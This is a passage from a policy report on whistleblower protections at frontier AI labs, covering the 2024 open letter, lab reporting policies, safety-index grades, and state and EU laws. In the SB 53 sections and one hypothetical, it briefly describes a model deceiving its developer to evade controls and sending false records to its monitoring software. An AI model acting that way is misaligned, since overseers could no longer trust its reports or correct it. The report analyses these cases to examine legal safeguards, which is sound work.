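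The third and fourth principles also overlap. Under the third, staff may raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets, but under the fourth they should use the anonymous process first if an adequate one exists. Saunders's examples suggest that using the process first matters most when a disclosure would include trade secrets, but the letter's wording covers concerns in general.

### How this would work for a skipped test

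Suppose a lab has promised that before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A researcher cannot find any test results for a model due for release in six weeks, and suspects that managers dropped the test to save time. The researcher asks the testing team and gets a vague answer.

If the lab has an adequate anonymous process, the researcher starts there. The researcher names the model, quotes the lab's promise and explains where the results should have been, but leaves out the test questions, which the board doesn't need and which could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The directors can ask to see the results the same day. They may discover that a contractor ran the test and the researcher didn't have access to the folder. The matter then ends without embarrassing the lab or revealing its secrets. If the lab did skip the test,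 the board still has time to order it or postpone the release.

The directors might instead ignore the report. The regulator and the independent organisation also have it, and either could question the lab. If nobody responds within 30 days, the fourth principle lets the researcher tell a reporter that the lab is about to release a model without the test it promised. The researcher might show the reporter an internal schedule that omits the test, but would still withhold the test questions and anything about how the lab built the model. The lab could not dismiss or sue the researcher for this.

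A 30-day wait would be useless if the release were only a week away. A process that cannot produce a response before a dangerous decision takes effect is arguably inadequate, but the letter doesn't address this.

If the lab had no anonymous process, the researcher could go to the reporter at once, taking the same care about what to reveal. Whatever happened to the report, the first principle would let the researcher quit and say publicly that the company couldn't be trusted to keep its promises.

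### Leaks of trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI told the signatories they were making a serious error. As Zvi records, he supported some form of whistleblower protection but thought this version would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement. He would have preferred a policy that only let staff discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

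The fourth principle sets conditions, so "carte blanche" is an exaggeration. Achiam's alternative would not help with the skipped test, because the evidence is confidential. Hilton, one of the signatories, made a similar point about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. Hilton thought the framework was well drafted, but worried that the teams applying it might not get enough time to do their work. An employee who discovered that the company had broken the framework could report the violation only to the company.

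The letter does not fully address Achiam's worry about danger. Its third principle protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but dangerous knowledge may be neither. For example, an employee might find a prompt that gets a released model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. Publishing the prompt would not help a rival copy the model, but it could help a terrorist. The signatories did ask people not to release confidential information unnecessarily, which would probably rule this out, but they could have added an explicit ban on publishing such details without giving up much.

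Zvi took a middle position. He supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good, since the threat of disclosure would cause a lot of damage and no promise not to retaliate would be credible. He preferred that people break the rules only when the stakes are high enough, and accept the consequences. He still thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist them. The weakness of his approach is that it relies on employees who are willing to lose their jobs.

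In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) favour a law that protects only reports made within the company or to appropriate government officials. They favour this limit to keep trade secrets from competitors, and accept that it leaves disclosures to the media unprotected. Under such a law, the researcher with the skipped test would be protected for the first step but not for the last.

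### Vague scope and false alarms

The letter doesn't define a risk-related concern precisely. Saunders defines it as an argument that a system "is causing now or could cause harm in the future", which could apply to almost any product. According to Newsday, Ziegler told the Associated Press that the group was concerned about fairness, misuse, job losses and manipulation as well as catastrophes. Zvi quotes a commentator called Anton, who mocked the letter as claiming a right to release confidential information "if the vibes are off".

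A narrower definition could exclude too much. US law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that such a danger may be difficult to prove for advanced AI, because experts disagree about the risks and it is hard to predict when they will arise. It describes an alternative protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover more real dangers, but also more mistaken reports. Broken promises are easier to judge, because a board can find out whether the lab ran a test it had promised without settling how dangerous the model is.

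Employees can also be wrong about the facts, since most of them see only part of what a lab does. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint to the New York Times. It concerned Microsoft, which some staff at OpenAI suspected of adding an updated GPT-4 to Bing before anyone had tested it properly. The company denied this. Readers couldn't tell who was right, but a regulator or an independent organisation could have asked for the test records.

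Newton also thought the signatories said surprisingly little about what safe development would look like. He acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. According to Gazetteer SF, Kokotajlo told a podcast that these agreements made it "tricky" to give examples, but added that public information was enough to understand the dangers of AI that surpasses humans. The second remark weakens the explanation a little, since he could have used public information to make a more detailed case. Newton still concluded that people inside the labs should be able to talk openly about the risks they see.

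### Trust inside the company and the authority of managers

Achiam predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those staff might block a launch or criticise it publicly afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues there had sought Askell's views on the ethics of launches, knowing this might delay or stop a release, because they trusted Askell to be reasonable and did not want to launch something with a serious problem. Zvi, who quotes both, added that someone who believes a launch is dangerous should try to stop it from inside the room.

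Askell's experience answers only half of Achiam's objection. It shows that colleagues can welcome someone who might stop a launch, but they may feel differently about someone who might later describe their meetings to a reporter. Managers could respond by putting less in writing, which would make it harder for both the board and the public to find out what happened. A trusted anonymous process should reduce this risk, because staff would rarely need to go to a reporter.

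Under the letter's proposals, employees could inform the board, but the board would still decide. The threat of public disclosure, however, could pressure a company into abandoning a lawful decision that its managers had made carefully. This is a greater problem when staff disagree with a judgement than when they report a broken promise. A researcher who went public because the lab had skipped the biological weapons test would be holding managers to their own policy. If the lab had run the test and managers had decided that the result was acceptable, the researcher would be replacing the managers' judgement with their own.

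Even when a decision is legal, there may be reason not to leave it entirely to managers. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law often takes years to catch up with a new technology. When the file-sharing service Napster began in 1999, it wasn't clear whether it was legal. By the time the courts had decided, new services were using slightly different technology, and the legal argument continued until 2005. A dangerous AI model could cause harm well before the law was clear.

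### How the companies responded

OpenAI did not accept or reject the four principles in its public response. A spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a new safety committee led by directors and safety staff, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. It also cited regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with company leaders, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME, and a Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times.

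According to AIWI, the hotline had opened in April, about two months before the letter. It met part of the second principle, but OpenAI did not say that reports would also go to a regulator or an independent organisation, or explain how employees could check that the hotline was anonymous. Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, given the commercial pressure to move quickly.

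## Reporting policies written by the labs

OpenAI answered the open letter by pointing to its hotline, but outsiders could not then read the hotline's rules. OpenAI (2024) published them that October in a three-page Raising Concerns Policy, the first such document from a frontier lab. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced it with a 13-page version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) described the new version as the most comprehensive policy any frontier lab had made public.

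Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy on reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which contains its main safety commitments. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the release partial because Anthropic covers lawbreaking and other misconduct in separate internal policies. In February 2026 Anthropic added to the public policy more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

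As of June 2026, the other three labs had published less. Google DeepMind relies on Google's public code of conduct and several unpublished internal policies. Meta's public code of conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only its personnel can open. xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026, has published no policy, only a statement that staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that it had not published its policy because the policy "only applies to xAI employees". This is a weak reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic also wrote their policies mainly for their own staff but published them.

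### How the five policies compare

The table compares the five labs' policies with the four principles in the 2024 letter: no bans on risk-related criticism, anonymous reporting, an open culture, and no retaliation for going public after other processes fail. The entries for Google DeepMind and xAI come mostly from a survey that the Future of Life Institute ran in late 2025. Many of Meta's come from the survey and scores in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Outsiders cannot check these three companies' answers against their actual policies.

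| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First principle: agreements against criticism | Only mutual ones, it says | None that could deter safety concerns, it says | Some clauses limit public disclosure | Enforces one against a former director | No answer |
| Second: who receives reports | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or a hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Board members, an ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or a third party | Under a planned AI protocol, a governance team and two senior AI managers | Managers, legal or HR |
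| Second: anonymity | Hotline with two-way messages | Hotline on an outside firm's system | Allowed, with technical protection | Allowed under the planned protocol | Allowed, with no stated technical protection |
| Second: whether the board sees reports | If Compliance escalates them | No separate board channel found | Staff can report to a board member | No separate board channel found | No separate board channel found |
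| Third: who may report | Staff and contractors; former staff only in the EU | Current and former staff, contractors | The same, with fewer channels for former staff and contractors | Current and former staff, contractors | Employees |
| Third: which subjects count | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | RSP violations; internal policies cover more | Lawbreaking, broken safety frameworks and other credible safety concerns | The same as Google DeepMind | Lawbreaking |
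| Third and fourth: reporting outside | Any authority; the media only where EU law allows | Regulators, journalists and others if internal channels fail, it says | The same, it says | Regulators; no protection found for going to the media | Regulators |
| Who investigates management | An internal team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The president receives reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer | The whistleblowing function | The whistleblowing function | The whistleblowing function |

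All five companies told the institute that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior managers without management's approval. This is less reassuring if those staff depend on the same managers for their jobs. When AIWI reviewed Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A report about Kaplan would have gone to the president, who was also a founder.

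No lab clearly provides the independent organisation that the second principle requires. OpenAI and Google DeepMind told the institute that staff can report to a third party, but this party could be the firm that runs a hotline. Such a firm can pass on a message without being able to judge whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of concerns than Anthropic's public policy. It includes any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, so a tester who finds weak safeguards can report them without identifying a broken law. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a general forum for safety concerns, and an anonymous channel specifically for RSP violations. A researcher worried about a danger that the RSP doesn't address might therefore have no anonymous channel, unless the unpublished policies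 provide one.

The labs have made the least progress on the fourth principle. OpenAI's policy classes leaks to the media as misconduct, alongside theft and bribery. In an accompanying statement, OpenAI (2026) added that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Yet in both surveys OpenAI chose the answer that it broadly protects people who go to outsiders, a category that included journalists. In the note accompanying its answer, OpenAI mentioned only agencies that enforce the law. Google DeepMind chose the same answer but has no published policy to compare it with.

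### One report under OpenAI's policy

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI discovers, three weeks before the launch of a new model, that colleagues tested an early version for hacking ability, trained it further and never repeated the test. The engineer believes the company's Preparedness Framework requires another test.

Staff can use the formal channels at any time, but OpenAI encourages them to try ordinary discussion first. For example, an engineer might raise a concern about a model's extra training in a launch meeting, and a manager might reply that the training was minor. OpenAI also asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and proper debate. This is sensible advice for most disagreements, but it could persuade a hesitant engineer to drop the matter. Speaking up in the meeting also makes a later anonymous report easier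 to trace.

OpenAI employees can report concerns to the Integrity Line, the company's hotline. OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that could identify the sender, and its Compliance team can ask questions through the line without learning who is answering.

OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an "AI Safety Concern", and it handles the two very differently. Compliance has to decide which kind of report it has received. For example, an engineer who reports that a team skipped a required second test may not know whether the team skipped it on purpose or forgot it.

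If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The engineer receives an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, but by then the model could have been public for nine days. The investigator also reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, which could be a problem if managers wanted the test skipped.

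The policy sets no deadline if Compliance treats the report as a safety concern. Compliance reviews the report with subject-matter experts, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. AIWI notes that it is unclear whether these experts are internal or external. The people who know most about the hacking test may be the same people who failed to repeat it.

The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the responsible managers knew about the missing test and accepted the risk, the reviewers may close the report as a business decision without judging whether the managers were right. Compliance can instead take the matter to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on severe risks, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The engineer cannot insist on any of these, and the Future of Life Institute points out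 that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the advisory group.

Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over, and the policy provides no appeal. OpenAI says it may contact some people 30 to 45 days after a misconduct investigation to ask about retaliation, but it does not promise this to people who raise safety concerns. If the engineer resigned over the launch, the ban on retaliation might no longer apply, because outside the EU the policy doesn't mention former employees.

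The engineer can also go to an outside authority, such as the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI. The policy allows this at any stage and forbids retaliation for it. Because the launch is three weeks away, it may be wise to contact the authority at the start.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute assesses these policies as part of a broader index of AI companies. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts assign letter grades. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: how much of a company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns.

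To measure quality, the institute scores each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether it promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and whether it lets staff raise safety concerns despite a confidentiality agreement. Most of the criteria come from an international standard, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Others concern AI, such as whether the policy protects people who report that a company has deceived an independent evaluator. A company scores 0 on any criterion for which the institute finds no information.

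| July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Governance grade | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The differences between the top three policies' scores are too small to mean much. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, though its policy describes exactly that. Changing this to 10 would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But the institute also gave OpenAI 10 for a separate channel for reports about senior executives, while AIWI found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. Changing that score to 0 would cancel the gain.

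Google DeepMind's score is harder to trust because it relies heavily on the company's own description of its internal policies. The institute gave the company 2 for making its policy accessible but 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media. Anthropic made the same claim about outside disclosure in the 2025 survey but scored 0 on that point. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful.

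The scores are more useful for finding weaknesses the labs share. All nine companies scored 0 for measuring how well their reporting systems work and for having an independent auditor certify them. Anthropic received full marks on the AI-specific points but only 3 out of 10 for investigations, because the institute found no deadlines or right of appeal. Only Meta scored above 0 for training its staff to use the reporting system.

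Meta also shows why the institute looks at past treatment as well as written rules. Its policy scored 4.7, not far behind the leaders. But Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting a memoir about the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta said the book violated a non-disparagement agreement. The case did not begin with a warning about AI, but it could discourage a Meta researcher from speaking publicly.

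### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. The Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral as labs that had not published their policies. One company, which the press has not identified, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

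AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the whole policy, including who can report, how investigations work and when staff can report outside the company. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the numbers of reports and retaliation complaints. AIWI placed OpenAI at Level 1 and raised Anthropic's rating after Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, but no lab had reached Level 2.

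These levels measure only openness, so a company could publish a bad policy and still reach Level 1. But publication lets outsiders find the policy's faults. AIWI argues that publishing has little downside for a company, because a reporting policy contains no trade secrets and it is hard to see what a competitor could gain from reading one.

Such scrutiny may have helped improve OpenAI's policy. The 2024 version relied heavily on the company's legal team. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the same team would have to defend OpenAI if a whistleblower took action against it. AIWI and a group of experts sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and AIWI found that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. Compliance now coordinates the process, though AIWI still could not tell how independent it is of the legal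 team and executives. OpenAI said it had already begun the revision when it received the recommendations, so they may explain only some of the changes.

AIWI also cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which placed Google among the bottom three. The evaluation covered corporate whistleblowing in general, so it is weak evidence of how Google DeepMind would handle a warning about a model.

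### What happens to actual reports

No frontier lab regularly publishes figures on how staff use its reporting system or what happens to their reports. According to AIWI, Anthropic once informally shared some usage information in a review of its RSP with METR. Anthropic has also promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy and have outsiders review it, but has not promised to publish the results. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

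A count of reports alone is easy to misread. If one lab receives 40 reports in a year and another of the same size receives two, the second may have fewer problems, or its staff may be afraid to use the hotline. AIWI therefore wants companies to publish the share of reports made anonymously, whether reporters were satisfied, and how many of them later left. It would be a bad sign if most people who used a hotline left within a year, even if the written policy was good.

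AIWI's interviews suggest that many AI staff don't know about or don't understand their company's reporting system. One person who answered its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using them, rather than dismissal. AIWI doesn't give percentages, and people willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues.

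Employees have some reason to be cautious about internal channels. AIWI reports that in 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the person had first reported internally. About three-quarters of the people who won awards from the agency had also reported internally first, so the 95% figure partly reflects where most people begin. It doesn't measure a particular employee's risk of retaliation.

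A written policy is still useful evidence of what a company has promised. If OpenAI took two months to update someone who had reported misconduct, that person could point to its 30-day commitment. But AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no rights an employee could enforce in court unless it expressly says it does and no at-will clause in the employment contract overrides it.

It can also be hard to tell whether a company has broken its own policy. OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, but it also treats mishandling restricted data as misconduct. Koch and two co-authors recount how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers dispute this. The policy alone is not enough to determine who is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether their jobs allowed it.

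## Laws in force in US states and the European Union

Unlike most company policies, a statute can give employees rights they can enforce in court. California and Connecticut have laws that protect some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York relies on a general labour law that protects more people than any of these. The European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to cover its AI Act.

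### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. One part, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA), specifies what AI companies must publish and report. Another adds whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code.

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. No frontier developer may retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, but only large ones must run an anonymous reporting channel.

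A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes injury, death or property damage
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or dies
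- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the TFAIA.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The definition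 excludes lawful activity by the federal government and falls in share value.

The definition leaves out some serious harms. If a chatbot encouraged 200 vulnerable people to hurt themselves over a year, there would be 200 separate incidents, and none would involve the kinds of conduct on the list. A model's attack on a hospital network might also fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed it, because a human was supervising the model.

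Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the law's harm threshold unprecedented in whistleblower law and too hard to meet. Luskin also objects to the exception for federal activity, pointing out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still damaged people's health. The threshold is high, but an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the risk reaches it, not proof that 51 people would have died.

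SB 53 also protects reports that a company has broken the TFAIA, which Sayidali and colleagues overlook when they write that it protects safety disclosures only above this threshold. The act requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If a covered employee discovers that a lab skipped a test its framework promised, they can report the breach without showing that the model is dangerous. This gives legal force only to the safety commitments in the framework. If a chief executive promised an extra test in an interview and the lab never ran it, an employee would have to argue that the promise was a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, which the TFAIA also forbids.

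Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. The law does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent experts. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects incident reports. Luskin adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

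SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making these reports. But it would not have stopped OpenAI from banning public criticism in its old exit agreements, because it does not protect warnings to the public.

### The anonymous channel and the courts

A large developer must provide a "reasonable" internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

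OpenAI's published policy doesn't promise monthly updates or a report to the board for safety concerns. Under quarterly reporting, if an employee reported a problem on January 5 with a model due for release on February 1, the directors might not hear about it until late March. The law also doesn't require the company to let anyone verify that the channel is anonymous, which the 2024 letter asked for.

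The rules on proof favour the employee. An employee who sues must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a lab dismisses a safety tester three weeks after the tester files a report, and gives missed deadlines as the reason. The timing and an angry email from a manager might be enough to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then need strong evidence that the deadlines were the real reason, such as written warnings from before the report.

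A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Luskin notes that SB 53 does not explicitly provide for back pay or damages, and lets companies use arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The law's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply when a company violates its framework or fails to report an incident, but not when it retaliates.

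Employees can combine SB 53 with other California remedies. Luskin points out that the state's courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, without having to meet a catastrophic threshold.

### Three people who report the same incident

Suppose a model starts sending false records to the software that monitors it, outside any test designed to provoke this. The lab analyzes the behavior and concludes that it makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but managers decide not to tell the Office of Emergency Services. After 15 days, three people who know about the incident each report it to the Attorney General.

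The risk evaluator who wrote the analysis has the strongest protection. Assessing such incidents is part of the evaluator's job, so SB 53 applies, and the lab appears to have broken the TFAIA by missing the deadline. Even if a court later finds that the incident did not meet the definition, the evaluator is still protected as long as they had reasonable cause to believe that it did.

An engineer outside the safety teams noticed the false records while repairing a server. The engineer is not a covered employee and has no legal right to the anonymous channel or the monthly updates. But SB 53 expressly preserves other employees' right to report violations under California's general whistleblower statute. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains, that statute requires only reasonable cause to believe the law has been broken, so it would protect the engineer for reporting the hidden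 incident.

If the lab had reported the incident on time, complied with its framework and carried on training the model, the evaluator could still report a catastrophic danger under SB 53, but the engineer would have no violation to report. Some employees are harder to classify. An engineer who protects model weights from theft probably manages the risk of a critical safety incident, even if nobody at the lab considers them safety staff.

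The third person is an independent contractor the lab hired for two months to help the evaluator. The contractor did the same work and saw the same records, but neither SB 53 nor the general statute protects them unless a court decides they were legally an employee. They can still report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which accepts reports from the public, but the lab could respond by ending the contract.

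### How the bill lost contractors

A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes protections for "employees and contractors" of large developers. The final law leaves out contractors and limits its special protections to employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

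According to the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, a committee amendment weakened California's AI safety bill on August 29, 2025, and by September 5 the bill had dozens of further additions and deletions. Erik Mebust, communications director for Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions.

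The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups wanted amendments. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had only been in print since late the previous week.

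The record does not show who asked for the narrower definition. Opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions, according to letters obtained by the San Francisco Public Press, but the legislature released no direct communications with Wiener about them. Wiener could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to say who had been involved.

Supporters have said little in response to the specific criticism. They could point to the law's findings, which favour "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its risks. They could also argue that risk staff are most likely to see and understand evidence of a catastrophe, and that other employees can still use the general statute. These are reasonable arguments for giving risk staff extra protection, but they don't justify excluding a contractor who does the same work and cannot use the general statute.

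### New York's broader labour law

Section 740 of New York's labour law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, applies to every industry. It covers all employees, former employees and individual independent contractors. They can report anything they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if it falls outside their job. The law sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

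New York law would protect the evaluator, the engineer and the contractor if they worked in an office there and reasonably believed that the model posed such a danger. It covers reports to a supervisor or to a public body, including Congress, the courts and government agencies, but not reports to the press. It also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity.

The main drawback is that, before going to a public body, a worker generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. A worker can skip these steps if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would destroy evidence or already knows and will do nothing. In the hidden incident, managers already know, so the evaluator could probably go straight to an agency.

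In New York, a worker has two years to sue and can ask for a jury trial. The court can order the employer to reinstate the worker, pay lost wages and legal fees, and pay punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. These remedies are clearer than those in SB 53. But New York does not hold the employer to SB 53's demanding standard of proof, and a worker who sues without any basis in law or fact may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

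New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, originally had a whistleblower section, which covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March 2026 removed the section. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The act will still help whistleblowers indirectly. For example, it requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and missing that deadline will violate state law. Section 740 will then protect someone who reports a late or missing notice, without requiring them to show how dangerous the incident was. This is a modest addition because section 740 already covers serious dangers, and the act doesn't give staff the internal anonymous channel that SB 53 requires.

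### Connecticut and Illinois

Connecticut and Illinois followed California's model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The whistleblower section of Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has applied since October 1, 2026, and uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee. It forbids developers from adopting or enforcing rules, policies or contracts that permit retaliation. Taken literally, this might not cover a manager who dismisses someone without relying on any rule, though Connecticut's general whistleblower law might.

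The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Large developers have until January 1, 2027 to set up an anonymous channel. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk, unlike California's, leaves out cases in which a model escapes its developer's control.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definition of a covered employee, but it also adds a sentence to the state's general whistleblower law protecting any employee who discloses a breach of the act in good faith. That sentence doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee could argue that it covers disclosures to a journalist. A court might disagree, because most of the surrounding provisions name a recipient.

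Illinois's general whistleblower law already protects employees who tell the government or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger". State laws mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, and Illinois is an exception, although Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the only one.

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws, and Cooley notes that the White House was urging it to do so in March 2026. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter to employees working on military projects.

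### The European route

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to ban retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report directly to an authority. If an employer punishes them, it must prove that it had a different, justified reason.

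The directive also protects people who disclose information publicly, such as to the press, if they have reported to an authority that did not take appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. This protection is close to the fourth principle of the 2024 letter. None of the US laws above clearly offers the same protection.

The directive applies to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, from August 2, 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sought to delay the act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the date for whistleblowers.

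The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so skipping an important safety test could be a breach. As Kiefer objects, EU law still leaves out most practices that are unsafe but legal, though the directive does cover conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without strictly breaking it.

The table shows how the laws apply to the same three people. In each entry, the person works in the place named and reports to a suitable authority. In New York, the person tells a supervisor first if the law requires it. The New York entries for breaches of AI law apply from January 2027.

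| Person and report | California | New York | EU country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluator, breach of AI law | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Risk evaluator, lawful but serious danger | Only if catastrophic | Protected | Only if it defeats a rule's purpose |
| Other engineer, breach of AI law | Protected by the general statute | Protected | Protected |
| Other engineer, lawful but serious danger | Not protected | Protected | Only if it defeats a rule's purpose |
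| Contractor, breach of AI law | Not protected | Protected | Protected |
| Contractor, lawful but serious danger | Not protected | Protected | Only if it defeats a rule's purpose |

The directive is less useful to frontier lab employees who work outside the EU. A researcher in San Francisco would probably struggle to use an EU country's employment law against an American employer. Google DeepMind's London staff cannot rely on the directive because the United Kingdom has left the EU.

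### The AI Office's tool and the code of practice

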